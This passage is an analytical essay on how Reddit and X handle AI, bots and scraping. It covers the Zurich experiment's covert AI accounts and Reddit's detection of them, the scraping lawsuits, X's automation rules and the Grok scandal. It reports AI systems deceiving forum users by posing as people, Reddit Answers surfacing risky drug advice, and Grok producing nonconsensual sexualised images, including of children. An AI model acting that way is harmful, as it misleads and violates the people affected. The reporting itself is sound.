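The moderators found this acceptable, noting that OpenAI had worked from a downloaded copy "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects". Nobody read an AI's argument believing that a person had written it, or received a reply based on guesses about their ethnicity. However, OpenAI's testers only rated other people's arguments, and a reply that impresses a tester may not persuade the person who wrote the post.

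OpenAI denies that the test was connected to its data licence from Reddit. It has not explained how it obtained the posts, and TechCrunch could not find out. The denial is plausible, because researchers have shared archives of r/ChangeMyView for years and OpenAI could have used one. But because the contract is secret, outsiders can't check whether it would have allowed such a test.

The people who wrote the posts had no say in either study. OpenAI's test avoided the harm of deceiving them, but they could not have refused if they objected to an AI company using their opinions to measure how well its models persuade.

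### The rules of March 2026

Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* describes new measures against bots that Steve Huffman announced in March 2026. Software accounts that Reddit considers useful get an "App" label. If an account shows signs of automation, Reddit can ask its operator to prove they are human and may restrict the account if they fail. Huffman expects these checks to be rare. Reddit also made it easier for users to report bots, and says it removes about 100,000 accounts a day.

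For now the checks use Face ID or a passkey, which is a login credential on a phone or computer that the owner unlocks with a face, fingerprint or code. Reddit does not learn the person's name, which matters on a site where people discuss illnesses and debts under pseudonyms. Reddit is also considering World ID, which scans people's faces with a device called the Orb.

These checks would probably not have stopped the Zurich experiment. A passkey shows that somebody with a device approved a request, but not who wrote the comments. A researcher looked at every comment from the semi-automated Zurich accounts, so that person could have unlocked a phone whenever Reddit asked. A check that limited each person to a few accounts would have been a bigger obstacle, because the team used 34.

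Reddit has also decided not to act against people who post AI-written text. Huffman called the practice annoying but part of how people will communicate, and said the aim for now was to make sure there is "a real, live human behind the accounts". Policing such posts would be hard, because software cannot reliably tell AI-written text from human writing and false accusations would hurt real users. But the rule leaves a large gap, since a marketer who posts a chatbot's hearing-aid review from an ordinary account would pass every check.

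Outsiders can verify some of this. Anyone can see whether a known bot carries the label, and users whom Reddit asks for proof can describe what happened. Outsiders can't verify the figure of 100,000 accounts a day, and it would be of little use if they could. It combines crude spam accounts that never posted with bots that had fooled people for months, and it leaves out how many real people Reddit removed by mistake and how many bots it missed.

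The Zurich experiment happens to provide a better measure of how many bots Reddit catches, because the number of bots is known. Reddit's spam filters had shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from everyone else, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a forum summary of 404 Media's reporting. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers' disclosure mentioned 13 accounts, the same number that the filters missed.

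Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, which is consistent with these numbers, and had since improved its detection tools. It also said it learned of the experiment only afterwards, so its filters had apparently flagged suspicious accounts without detecting what they were doing. The researchers wrote that no user suggested an AI had written the comments, though they never asked users directly.

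One test of 34 accounts can't establish how well Reddit catches bots in general, and the company's tools have changed since 2025. An independent researcher could repeat the test ethically in forums whose moderators and members had agreed to take part. The researcher would run a known number of harmless bots alongside real people, then report how many bots Reddit missed, how many people it wrongly flagged, and how quickly it flagged accounts. Reddit would have to give permission, since its rules, like X's limits on researchers, would otherwise forbid the test.

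### Reddit Answers

Reddit also gives users its own AI search tool, Reddit Answers, which retrieves relevant posts and comments and summarises them, with links to the discussions.

Unlike the Zurich bots, Reddit Answers doesn't pose as a person or claim to have survived anything. But labeling an AI's answers does not make them harmless. The chatbot that moved opinions ten times as far in the experiment by Velez and colleagues was openly an AI. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules are not enough, and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible. Reddit has no evident reason to have its tool argue for a political view, and nobody has reported that it does, but the tool has reportedly caused harm by giving bad advice.

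In October 2025, 404 Media reported that Reddit Answers had suggested kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects, in response to a question about managing pain without opioids. When asked about heroin, it quoted a user who credited the drug with saving their life. The comment was real, but in its original thread other users could reply to it and vote it down. In a summary, it looked more like a recommendation from Reddit itself.

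Moderators of health forums had a particular reason to object to Reddit showing AI-written answers beneath ordinary posts. Many of them remove medical advice from strangers, and the answers could include such advice from forums with looser rules. At the time of the report, moderators could not switch the feature off. In response, Reddit stopped showing related answers beneath posts on sensitive topics. After that, fewer people probably came across such advice without looking for it, but Reddit still decided which topics were sensitive.

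The volunteers who run r/ChangeMyView could ban every outsider's AI from their discussions, and Reddit's lawyers backed them when somebody broke the rule. In October 2025, moderators had no such power over Reddit's own AI. One argument for treating the two differently is that Reddit can correct its own tool centrally, and a search feature that worked in only some forums would be less useful. But that concerns the quality of the product and doesn't explain why a forum for patients should have to display the answers on its own pages.

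If Reddit let moderators turn off its AI answers in their forums, its assistant would get less use, but Reddit would learn from the moderators' choices. If most medical forums turned the answers off and most gaming forums kept them, Reddit would have a fair idea of where the people who know those communities expect its AI to do harm.

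## Lawsuits over scraping and outside AI agents

Reddit can close an account or threaten a university, but a company can copy its pages without an account and ignore the threats. Platforms have therefore taken scrapers and AI companies to court, where they are in an awkward position because they don't own most of what they want to protect.

### What a platform can sue over

Suppose a scraper copies Lena's post from X. Lena owns the copyright and could sue for infringement, but an American author must first register the work with the Copyright Office, which hardly anyone does for a post. X can't sue for infringement because its licence is non-exclusive, and US law reserves that claim for copyright owners and exclusive licensees.

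The platform needs a right of its own. Most of the candidates come from state law, where the platform meets copyright preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that protect equivalent rights. Without that rule, a state could give X the control over copying that Congress gave to Lena. The main candidates are:

- Breach of contract. The platform argues that the scraper accepted its terms and broke them. It has to show that the scraper agreed, which is hard when nobody clicked on anything, and that the terms cover what the scraper did.
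- Trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, here the platform's servers. California courts require actual harm, such as slower servers.
- Interference with contract. The scraper knowingly disrupted the platform's contracts with other people, such as its privacy promises to users.
- Unjust enrichment and unfair competition. The scraper profited at the platform's expense, or used unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
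- Anti-circumvention. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a federal law aimed at the piracy of DVDs and software, forbids getting round a technical barrier that controls access to a copyrighted work. Preemption is no obstacle, because the claim is itself federal.
- Unauthorised access. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation.

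An anti-circumvention claim needs a real barrier. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein ruled in a publisher's case against OpenAI that a crawler does not break anti-circumvention law by ignoring robots.txt (Sookman 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*).

### The Bright Data rulings of 2024

Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, won two cases against social platforms in 2024, both in the federal court for northern California.

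In January, Judge Edward Chen ruled against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on its contract claim against Bright Data. Meta's terms governed people's use of its services, and he concluded that they did not prohibit collecting public pages while logged out. Bright Data had held Meta accounts, but Meta had no evidence that the company scraped pages behind the login. Meta dropped the case a few weeks later.

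X lost on broader grounds in May, when Judge William Alsup dismissed its complaint. He ruled that X had not plausibly alleged that Bright Data's scraping harmed its servers, and that its claims over the copying and sale of posts conflicted with federal copyright law. In his view, X was in effect using its terms to set up a private copyright system that would let it charge for posts it did not own, block copying that their authors would welcome, and forbid fair use, which is copying that the law allows without permission.

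X also cited its users' privacy, but Alsup gave this argument little weight because X was willing to let others copy the same posts if they paid.

Other judges did not have to follow either decision, and platforms could still rewrite their terms or plead more specific harm.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit's June 2025 complaint against Anthropic made five claims under California law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with contract and unfair competition. It did not claim copyright infringement. Reddit alleged that Anthropic's bots visited its site about 100,000 times (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). It also alleged that Anthropic ignored Reddit's robots.txt file while publicly saying that it respected such files.

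Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that Reddit was really complaining about copying, which would make it a copyright case and so a federal one. Copyright law would have suited Anthropic much better, because Reddit could not sue for infringement of its users' posts and Anthropic could have argued fair use, which is a defence to copyright claims but not to contract claims.

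Judge Trina Thompson had to apply the two-part test in section 301 of the Copyright Act. A state-law claim is preempted if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the state right is equivalent to one that copyright grants. The rights aren't equivalent if the state claim requires an "extra element" that changes its nature. In the 2004 case that set out this approach for California's federal courts, a screenwriter could sue a film studio under state law because he alleged an implied promise to pay for his idea, and copyright law doesn't enforce such promises.

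Thompson sent the case back to state court in March 2026. She agreed with Anthropic that copyright covers the material on Reddit, but found that every claim had an extra element beyond those of a copyright claim. According to *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the contract claim concerned methods of access and the protection of Reddit's systems, the unjust enrichment and trespass claims involved the alleged bypassing of technical safeguards, and the unfair competition claim included Anthropic's alleged misstatement about robots.txt.

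The extra element in the interference claim was users' privacy. Thompson reasoned that Reddit was trying to protect privacy rights created by its contracts with users, and that these rights have nothing to do with copying or distribution, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026). Reddit's promise to honour deletions therefore helped keep the case out of federal court.

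The order supports Reddit less than some of its language suggests. Thompson wrote that Anthropic was "contractually bound" by Reddit's user agreement, but she was relying on Reddit's allegations and deciding only which court should hear the case. Courts resolve doubts about that question against the party that moved the case, here Anthropic. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer accepted that the agreement allows bots but not scraping. He did not accept that Anthropic had agreed to its terms, and called Reddit's contract theory "an allegation of a bargain".

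Thompson's order and Alsup's ruling are also easier to reconcile than they look. Alsup found that X had not plausibly alleged harm to its servers, while Thompson didn't have to decide whether Reddit's evidence of harm was good enough. Reddit also focused its complaint on access, broken promises and privacy, and said less about the sale of posts, the issue that had defeated X's case. But if a judge in San Francisco finds that Anthropic's visits did no measurable harm and that no contract existed, most of what remains will look like a complaint about copying, and Anthropic can probably raise preemption again then. Rijo reported that by late September 2026 Anthropic had not yet had to answer the claims on their merits.

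### Posts taken from Google's results

In October 2025 Reddit sued three scraping businesses, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, along with Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. Reddit alleged that they had copied its posts without visiting its site. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses them of getting around data protections on an "industrial" scale.

Google's results pages show short extracts from Reddit. SerpApi, a company of about 42 people, sends Google large numbers of automated searches and sells the results. In January 2025 Google launched SearchGuard to try to stop such searches. It sends each unfamiliar visitor a small piece of code as a test. An ordinary browser passes this test without the user noticing, while most bots fail and get no results. SerpApi allegedly disguised its searches as human ones and shared the result of a passed test with machines that had not taken it. Perplexity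 then allegedly used the extracts for retrieval, not training.

Reddit's evidence for this route included a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. The post's content appeared in Perplexity's results within hours, according to press coverage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing ‘Data Scraper’ Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025). If Reddit set up the test properly, the content almost certainly came through Google, but the test can't show which company fetched it.

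Perplexity replied that its answers draw on public information and that buying scraped data is not circumvention. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reported that the company complained of a "daisy chain" of steps between itself and any wrongdoing. Reddit's user agreement leaves copyright with users, so SerpApi argued that Reddit had suffered no injury it could sue over.

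Judge Paul Engelmayer, in New York, let most of the case proceed in July 2026, for reasons summarized in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Reddit could sue without owning the posts, because section 1203 of the Act allows a claim by "any person injured". He found several plausible injuries. Reddit holds copyright in tens of thousands of posts and comments that it wrote itself. It may have lost a licence fee, because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy one. Its reputation may also have suffered, because scrapers defeat its deletion feature, which helps people talk candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility.

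He also accepted that SearchGuard controls access even though any person can read the same page, comparing it to a facial-recognition lock that opens only for a home's residents. Perplexity could be liable as well as SerpApi, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity itself ran the searches with SerpApi's tool.

Engelmayer dismissed three of Reddit's claims. He rejected the one under section 1201(b), which covers tools for bypassing limits on how people use a work once they have access to it, because SearchGuard only controls access. He also held that copyright law preempted the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, because the allegation of bypassing a barrier did not make them different enough from a complaint about copying. Four months earlier, Thompson had accepted a similar allegation as an extra element. The two judges sit in different federal circuits and were answering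 different procedural questions, but they seem to disagree on this point.

### Why Google lost over the same barrier

Google had also sued SerpApi under section 1201, in December 2025. On 20 July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed all of Google's claims, though she rejected several of SerpApi's arguments. She agreed with Engelmayer that a company can sue without owning the copyright, and found that Google had adequately alleged circumvention.

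PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* describes two other points on which Google lost. Google had said that its results were compilations of public information that only sometimes included copyrighted material, such as a licensed picture in an information box. Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed the part of the claim covering pages with no copyrighted work, because SearchGuard isn't protecting one there. For pages that do contain copyrighted work, the law requires a barrier to operate "with the authority of the copyright owner". Google had licences to display the pictures but had alleged nothing about their terms, and a licence to display a work does not by itself include permission to restrict access to it.

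Reddit did better partly because it sued over extracts several sentences long, which Engelmayer thought could be original enough for copyright. Its business of selling posts also strengthened its case, because the contracts it described restricted how Google could use the posts and required Google to guard them.

Google tried to gain the same advantage. Its amended complaint in August relied heavily on Reddit, which said it had always authorised its partners to protect the posts and had specifically asked Google for technical measures, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms*. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the amended complaint on 9 November. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that she found the Reddit licence did not show the owners had authorised SearchGuard. She also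 rejected Google's argument that its own privacy policy counted as permission.

These owners are people like Lena. When she joins Reddit, she lets it license her posts to others, but nobody asks her whether Google should block other companies' software from accessing them. Engelmayer thought a broad grant of rights could be enough, even if users hadn't approved a particular barrier. His reading is more practical, because no company could ask millions of people about each security measure. But it also lets a platform use its users' authority against a scraper without asking or knowing whether they object to scraping.

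Neither case has reached trial. The court gave Google until 30 November to file a third version of its complaint and said it would otherwise dismiss the case permanently. However, Gonzalez Rogers did not declare SerpApi's scraping lawful (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*).

### When a user's own AI agent visits

A scraper collects pages for its own business, while an AI agent may visit a site because one person asked it to, often using that person's account. The leading case on this difference concerns Amazon, but its reasoning could also apply when someone asks an agent to read or answer messages on a social platform.

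Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of this process. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's equivalent, saying that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms.

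On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power Ventures had gathered people's Facebook data with their permission, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that users' permission was not enough once the platform had refused. Chesney drew the same distinction between permission from Amazon's shoppers and permission from Amazon.

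The Ninth Circuit cancelled her order on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) describes the judges' reasoning. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The judges wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." Perplexity is a company, but in their view it did not access Amazon's computers. The shopper did, through their own computer, with the Assistant's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

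The decision covers only the CFAA, its Californian equivalent and the facts before the court, so Perplexity could still face other claims, such as trespass. An agent that runs in a browser on Lena's laptop, as the Assistant does, is close to the facts of the case. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User works from OpenAI's own servers, so a court could more easily say that OpenAI accessed the site. A crawler that collects posts for training isn't acting for an individual user, so the decision gives its operator little help.

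The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with its customers. Social platforms can do the same. If X forbids agents, it may be unable to use the CFAA against the company that built Lena's agent, but it could close her account. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, a law professor, asks whether platforms might sue users. A ruling that protects AI companies by treating the user as the visitor could leave only the user responsible.

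### Whose loss and whose money

Each company has users or customers who might benefit from its lawsuit, but the role of their interests differs greatly across the four recent cases.

| Case | What the company says it lost | How users' interests come in | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit v. Anthropic | Control over access to its servers and posts | Privacy promises support the interference claim | March 2026: returned to state court |
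| Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity | A possible licence fee, reputation, control of its own posts | Defeated deletions support the claim of lost reputation | July 2026: most anti-circumvention claims proceed |
| Google v. SerpApi | Computing costs, the value of its licences, relations with licensors | Almost not at all | November 2026: dismissed, with leave to amend |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Control over its shop | Privacy and security of customers' accounts | August 2026: order against Perplexity cancelled |

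In all of these lawsuits, any damages would go to the company that sued. Under section 1201, a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. This formula fits automated traffic badly, since SerpApi calculated that the minimum, multiplied by Google's own count of its searches, came to $7.06 trillion. Contract damages usually measure what the plaintiff lost, which for Reddit would be something like the price of a licence. Lena's distress at seeing a deleted post in a chatbot's answer is not Reddit's loss, so no court would include it in the damages.

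The privacy arguments have substance, though. A platform that tells a court that scrapers undermine deletion has a reason to make deletion work, since the other side can demand its records and show where deletion fails. Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025) reports that Reddit wants money and an order to stop the scraping and use of its data. Whatever Reddit's motives, such an order could help users by keeping their deleted posts out of new AI answers.

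A settlement would show more clearly than the complaints whether the lawsuit benefits users as well as Reddit. If Anthropic paid Reddit, signed a licence and kept everything it had already collected, users' deleted comments would be no better protected in Anthropic's existing copies. Users would gain something if Anthropic instead had to remove deleted posts from its stored data and let an auditor check. The parties could keep either kind of settlement secret, so outsiders would need to see the terms, or at least the deletion clauses, to tell which one they had reached.

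### The open-web objection

Many critics object to these lawsuits even when they dislike the defendants. In Techdirt's *Reddit's ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), Mike Masnick places such suits among attempts to wall off the web and charge for access. According to Novaknown, he also opposes Google's suit against SerpApi, though he calls SerpApi's behaviour "sketchy".

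The objection is that anyone may read a public page, so software should be able to as well. Search engines, web archives and much research depend on automated reading. If a company can turn a test for bots into a legal barrier, it can decide who may build anything from public material. Google is an especially awkward plaintiff because it built its search engine by copying other people's pages. Meredith Rose, a copyright specialist at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, said that Google had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner". To win, it must argue that its results are full of other people's copyrighted work, which may not help it defend its own AI summaries.

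Researchers who scrape posts also risk being sued. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that scraped posts to report on misinformation on the platform, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* argues that such suits threaten research with ruinous liability. The Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also supported Perplexity against Amazon, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla filed a separate brief supporting Perplexity.

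Platforms reply that reading one page differs from copying millions. People can still read Reddit in the search results, and SearchGuard is meant to stop only machines. Bulk copying costs the platform money, and a licence's deletion terms don't bind scrapers. Platforms also say that nobody would pay for a licence if a scraper could supply the same posts without one.

The reply is persuasive about bulk copying and deletion, but much weaker when a person sends an agent to read a page they could open themselves. The agent's visit need not cost the platform much more than the person's own, so the platform mainly loses the chance to show advertisements. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity made this argument against Amazon, accusing it of suppressing a rival that bypasses its advertising and upselling.

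Platforms often add that outsiders can use the official channel instead, which is possible only if one exists. According to Novaknown, Google's search API allows at most 10,000 queries a day, has closed to new customers and will shut down on 1 January 2027, while its fuller service is open only to partners.

Scrapers that win in court may still lose access to public pages. Under Chen's reading of Meta's terms, a scraper that never logs in may never have agreed to them. That gives every platform a reason to require a login to view its pages, which Reddit plans to test.

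## X, whose owner builds Grok

Reddit earns money when other companies build AI from its users' posts, but X's owner builds its own AI, so it has more reason to keep the posts for its own model, Grok. Grok is a chatbot that answers questions, replies in public threads and edits pictures inside X. It was first made by xAI, an AI company controlled by Elon Musk, who also controlled X. xAI bought X in March 2025 in a deal that KnowTechie put at $33 billion. Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026, according to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026), and Grok's maker is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

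### Who may train on users' posts

X has changed its rules on AI several times since 2023:

- 2023: X changed its privacy policy to allow AI training on public posts, as iAfrica reported.
- November 2024: X allowed outside "collaborators" to train their own models on users' data unless a user opted out. X had not made clear how to do so, as Morris (2024), in *Twitter/X will now allow third parties to train AI models*, pointed out a month earlier.
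- March 2025: xAI bought X.
- June 2025: X banned developers from training large models on its posts. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API*, dates the change to 4 June.
- January 2026: X began to count what people type into its AI features, and what those features produce, as users' content.
- October 2026: X made users responsible for features that act on their behalf. It also stated that its ban on class actions covers its corporate affiliates where the law allows, according to X's own summary.

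In November 2024, X was treating other AI developers as possible customers. Seven months later, when it was owned by an AI company, X added the ban on training "a foundation or frontier model" to its developer agreement. X's summary of its developer rules lists AI training as "Prohibited (except for Grok)".

The summary rules out training any machine-learning model, which would include a small program that learns to recognise bots, while the contract mentions only large general-purpose models. A cautious university lawyer would probably follow the stricter summary.

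Vidonne thought X was likely protecting the competitive value of its posts, and noted that X could still sell them to partners it chose. The contract supports this reading, because it lists the ban alongside a rule against building a substitute for X's own apps. Still, the ban means that fewer developers may train on Lena's posts. Her only protection against training by Grok's maker is an opt-out setting that X introduced in 2024, which helps only people who know about it.

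X's January 2026 terms extended its claims beyond posts to AI prompts and outputs, which the 2024 terms did not expressly name, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. If Lena asks Grok on X about her hearing loss, her question now falls under the same "any purpose" licence as a public post. The new terms also make her responsible for what Grok produces at her request.

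Grok also exists as a separate app with its own terms. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), logged-in users can choose whether their content trains the models. But a user who logs in with an X account lets SpaceXSI import their post history, including posts "to and from all accounts (public or protected)" that they can view. Only approved followers can see a protected account's posts. The clumsy wording seems to mean that a follower of Lena's protected account could give SpaceXSI her posts by logging in with X.

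### The Irish inquiry into Grok's training

Europe is the only place where a regulator has stopped X from training on posts, at least for a time. X used Europeans' posts to train Grok from 7 May to 1 August 2024, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the whole EU, took X to the Irish High Court. X pledged on 8 August to stop and made the pledge permanent in September. The regulator then ended its case, according to Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts*.

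The pledge left open whether the training had been lawful. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into that question and whether X had been open enough with users about the training. The commission did not say which months of training it would examine.

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data. Consent requires an active choice, and X had offered only an opt-out. An opt-out fits better with "legitimate interests", a ground that Meta has also relied on for its training in Europe. It applies if the effect on the people concerned does not outweigh the company's interest. X's case is helped by the fact that the posts were public and users could refuse. It is weakened because many people wrote their posts years before Grok existed, and people mentioned in posts may not have an account, so they would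 have no setting to change.

No decision appears to have become public by early December 2026, 20 months after the inquiry began. If the regulator finds against X, it can fine the company, but it will struggle to get the posts' influence removed from finished models.

The pledge is also hard to check. X's October 2026 terms, as archived by ConductAtlas, include a worldwide training licence with no exception for Europeans, so a European who reads them would not learn of the pledge. The missing exception doesn't show that X has resumed training on Europeans' posts. To confirm that X has kept the pledge, the regulator would need records of the data used to train each version of Grok since August 2024.

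### What Grok did to people's pictures

In July 2025 xAI released a new version of Grok's image and video tool with a "spicy" mode that removed protections around adult content (Duong, 2026, *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*). In late December, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, which took only a picture and a few words. Grok undressed people in the photographs without their consent, including children, and the altered pictures then circulated on X.

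*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images, which comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that X had earlier sued over its research. AI Forensics, another group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, it found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the material, and 81% of those images showed people who presented as women. "Minimal attire" is a loose category that can include pictures people made of themselves, so the 53% is not a rate of abuse. It does show that this was a common use of the tool, which X could not easily have overlooked.

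X first defended itself by blaming users. In early January its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, in a statement quoted by Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). People who ask for such pictures are responsible for them, but X does more here than host what users upload, because its own chatbot made the pictures and could have refused. Punishing the user afterwards does little for the person pictured, because others may already have copied the image.

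By 15 January, three weeks after the start of the period AI Forensics studied, X had told the British regulator that it had taken measures to stop people using the Grok account to make intimate images. X promised to end the "undressing" of real people in places where it is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). If X applies that limit based on the user's location, people in countries with weaker laws could still use Grok to "undress" a woman in Britain.

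The measures did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Vergnolle attributes the failure partly to staffing, citing internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An estimated 83.5 million people were using Grok each month by the end of that year. X presumably had many more moderators, but they dealt with users' posts, and in this case the harmful material came from the company's own product.

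### What the regulators have done

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and act against it. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's changes three days later but kept the case open.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some accounts without an age check could see pornography. X fixed that flaw, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice, which must come before any penalty. The largest possible fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

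Ofcom can investigate Grok only as part of X. The Online Safety Act does not cover how the separate Grok service generates illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom therefore gives less protection to people whose pictures Grok alters on the separate service than to people whose pictures it alters on X.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The DSA requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the serious risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026.

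Its case depends partly on whether Grok belongs to X's service. X could point out that another company makes the chatbot. Vergnolle, who examined the corporate and technical links, argues that every version of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that X should have assessed. SpaceXSI's terms support this for the version inside X, since they let X's terms govern its use.

The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a second Irish inquiry in February into whether X had a lawful basis for processing the images, built in safeguards and assessed the risks in advance. The UK's Information Commissioner is also investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, and GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm* (2026) mentions criminal proceedings in France. None of these authorities appears to have announced a finding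 against X over the images.

An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new prohibitions while it isn't enforcing the law it has. The ban does fill a gap, because the DSA requires very large platforms to assess risks, and a nudification app need not belong to one. But the DSA already applied to Grok on X when the scandal began, and in that case the Commission's slowness is the more serious problem.

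### X's rules for other people's AI

X sets strict conditions for bots that outside developers run. A bot must carry an "Automated" label, name its operator and link to an account managed by a person. Under X's *Automation rules* (2026), it may reply only to people who have asked to hear from it or clearly shown that they want to, and only once per interaction. A bot that writes its replies with AI also needs X's written approval before it starts, which X says is meant to protect users and prevent misuse.

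In February 2026 X built part of the policy into its API, which now rejects an automated reply unless the author of the original post has mentioned or quoted the bot, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, called the campaign "Operation Kill the bots."

The new block probably spares users a good deal of spam, since marketers can no longer use the API to reply to everyone who complains about, say, a hearing aid. But it doesn't affect accounts run by scripting an ordinary browser. X still has to find those itself, and they are the most likely to pass for people.

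X's automation rules are written for outside developers and do not mention Grok. Grok would meet some of them anyway, because it replies under its own name when somebody tags it, and few users would take it for a person. But the approval rule has X decide in advance whether another company's AI is safe enough to talk to its users. Nobody independent makes that decision about Grok, because X and Grok's developer belong to the same group.

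The consent rule would not have prevented the image scandal either, whoever ran the bot. It requires consent only from the person who receives a reply. A stranger who tagged Grok under a woman's photograph and asked it to undress her had requested the reply, so the rule would have allowed it without the woman's consent. To protect her, the rule would have had to require her consent before any AI edited her picture.

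X could show that the approval process is about safety by publishing its criteria, how many AI reply bots it has approved and refused, and the result of the same review of Grok. If X refused outside bots for faults that Grok also had, the process would look more like protection from competitors.

### Measuring bots from outside

An outside researcher could test whether the February block reduced spam by comparing the share of automated replies before and after it, but X's rules make that difficult.

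The official API became cheaper for small projects in April 2026, when X replaced its $200 entry-level plan with pay-per-use charges (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). But X's *Developer Policy* forbids developers to use the API to measure spam on X, except as the policy permits, and requires written permission to publish findings about behaviour that breaks X's rules. X can therefore keep an embarrassing bot count from being published by refusing permission.

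The researcher could instead scrape X, but that breaches its terms. Since November 2024, those terms have required anyone who breaches them and requests, views or accesses more than a million posts within 24 hours to pay X $15,000 for each million. The clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Liquidated Damages for Excessive Post Access US* (2026), also covers people who help others do this. For users in the EU and the UK the sum is €15,000, according to ConductAtlas' *Liquidated Damages for High-Volume Post Access*.

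A researcher who wants to read the last 100 posts of 10,000 randomly chosen accounts, a million posts in all, can stay well under the limit by spreading the work over two days. X could still close the researcher's account, but the fixed sum would not apply.

Finding a coordinated network is harder, because the evidence is many accounts posting similar things at about the same time. A researcher who scraped ten million posts the day before an election would owe $150,000, which few university departments could pay.

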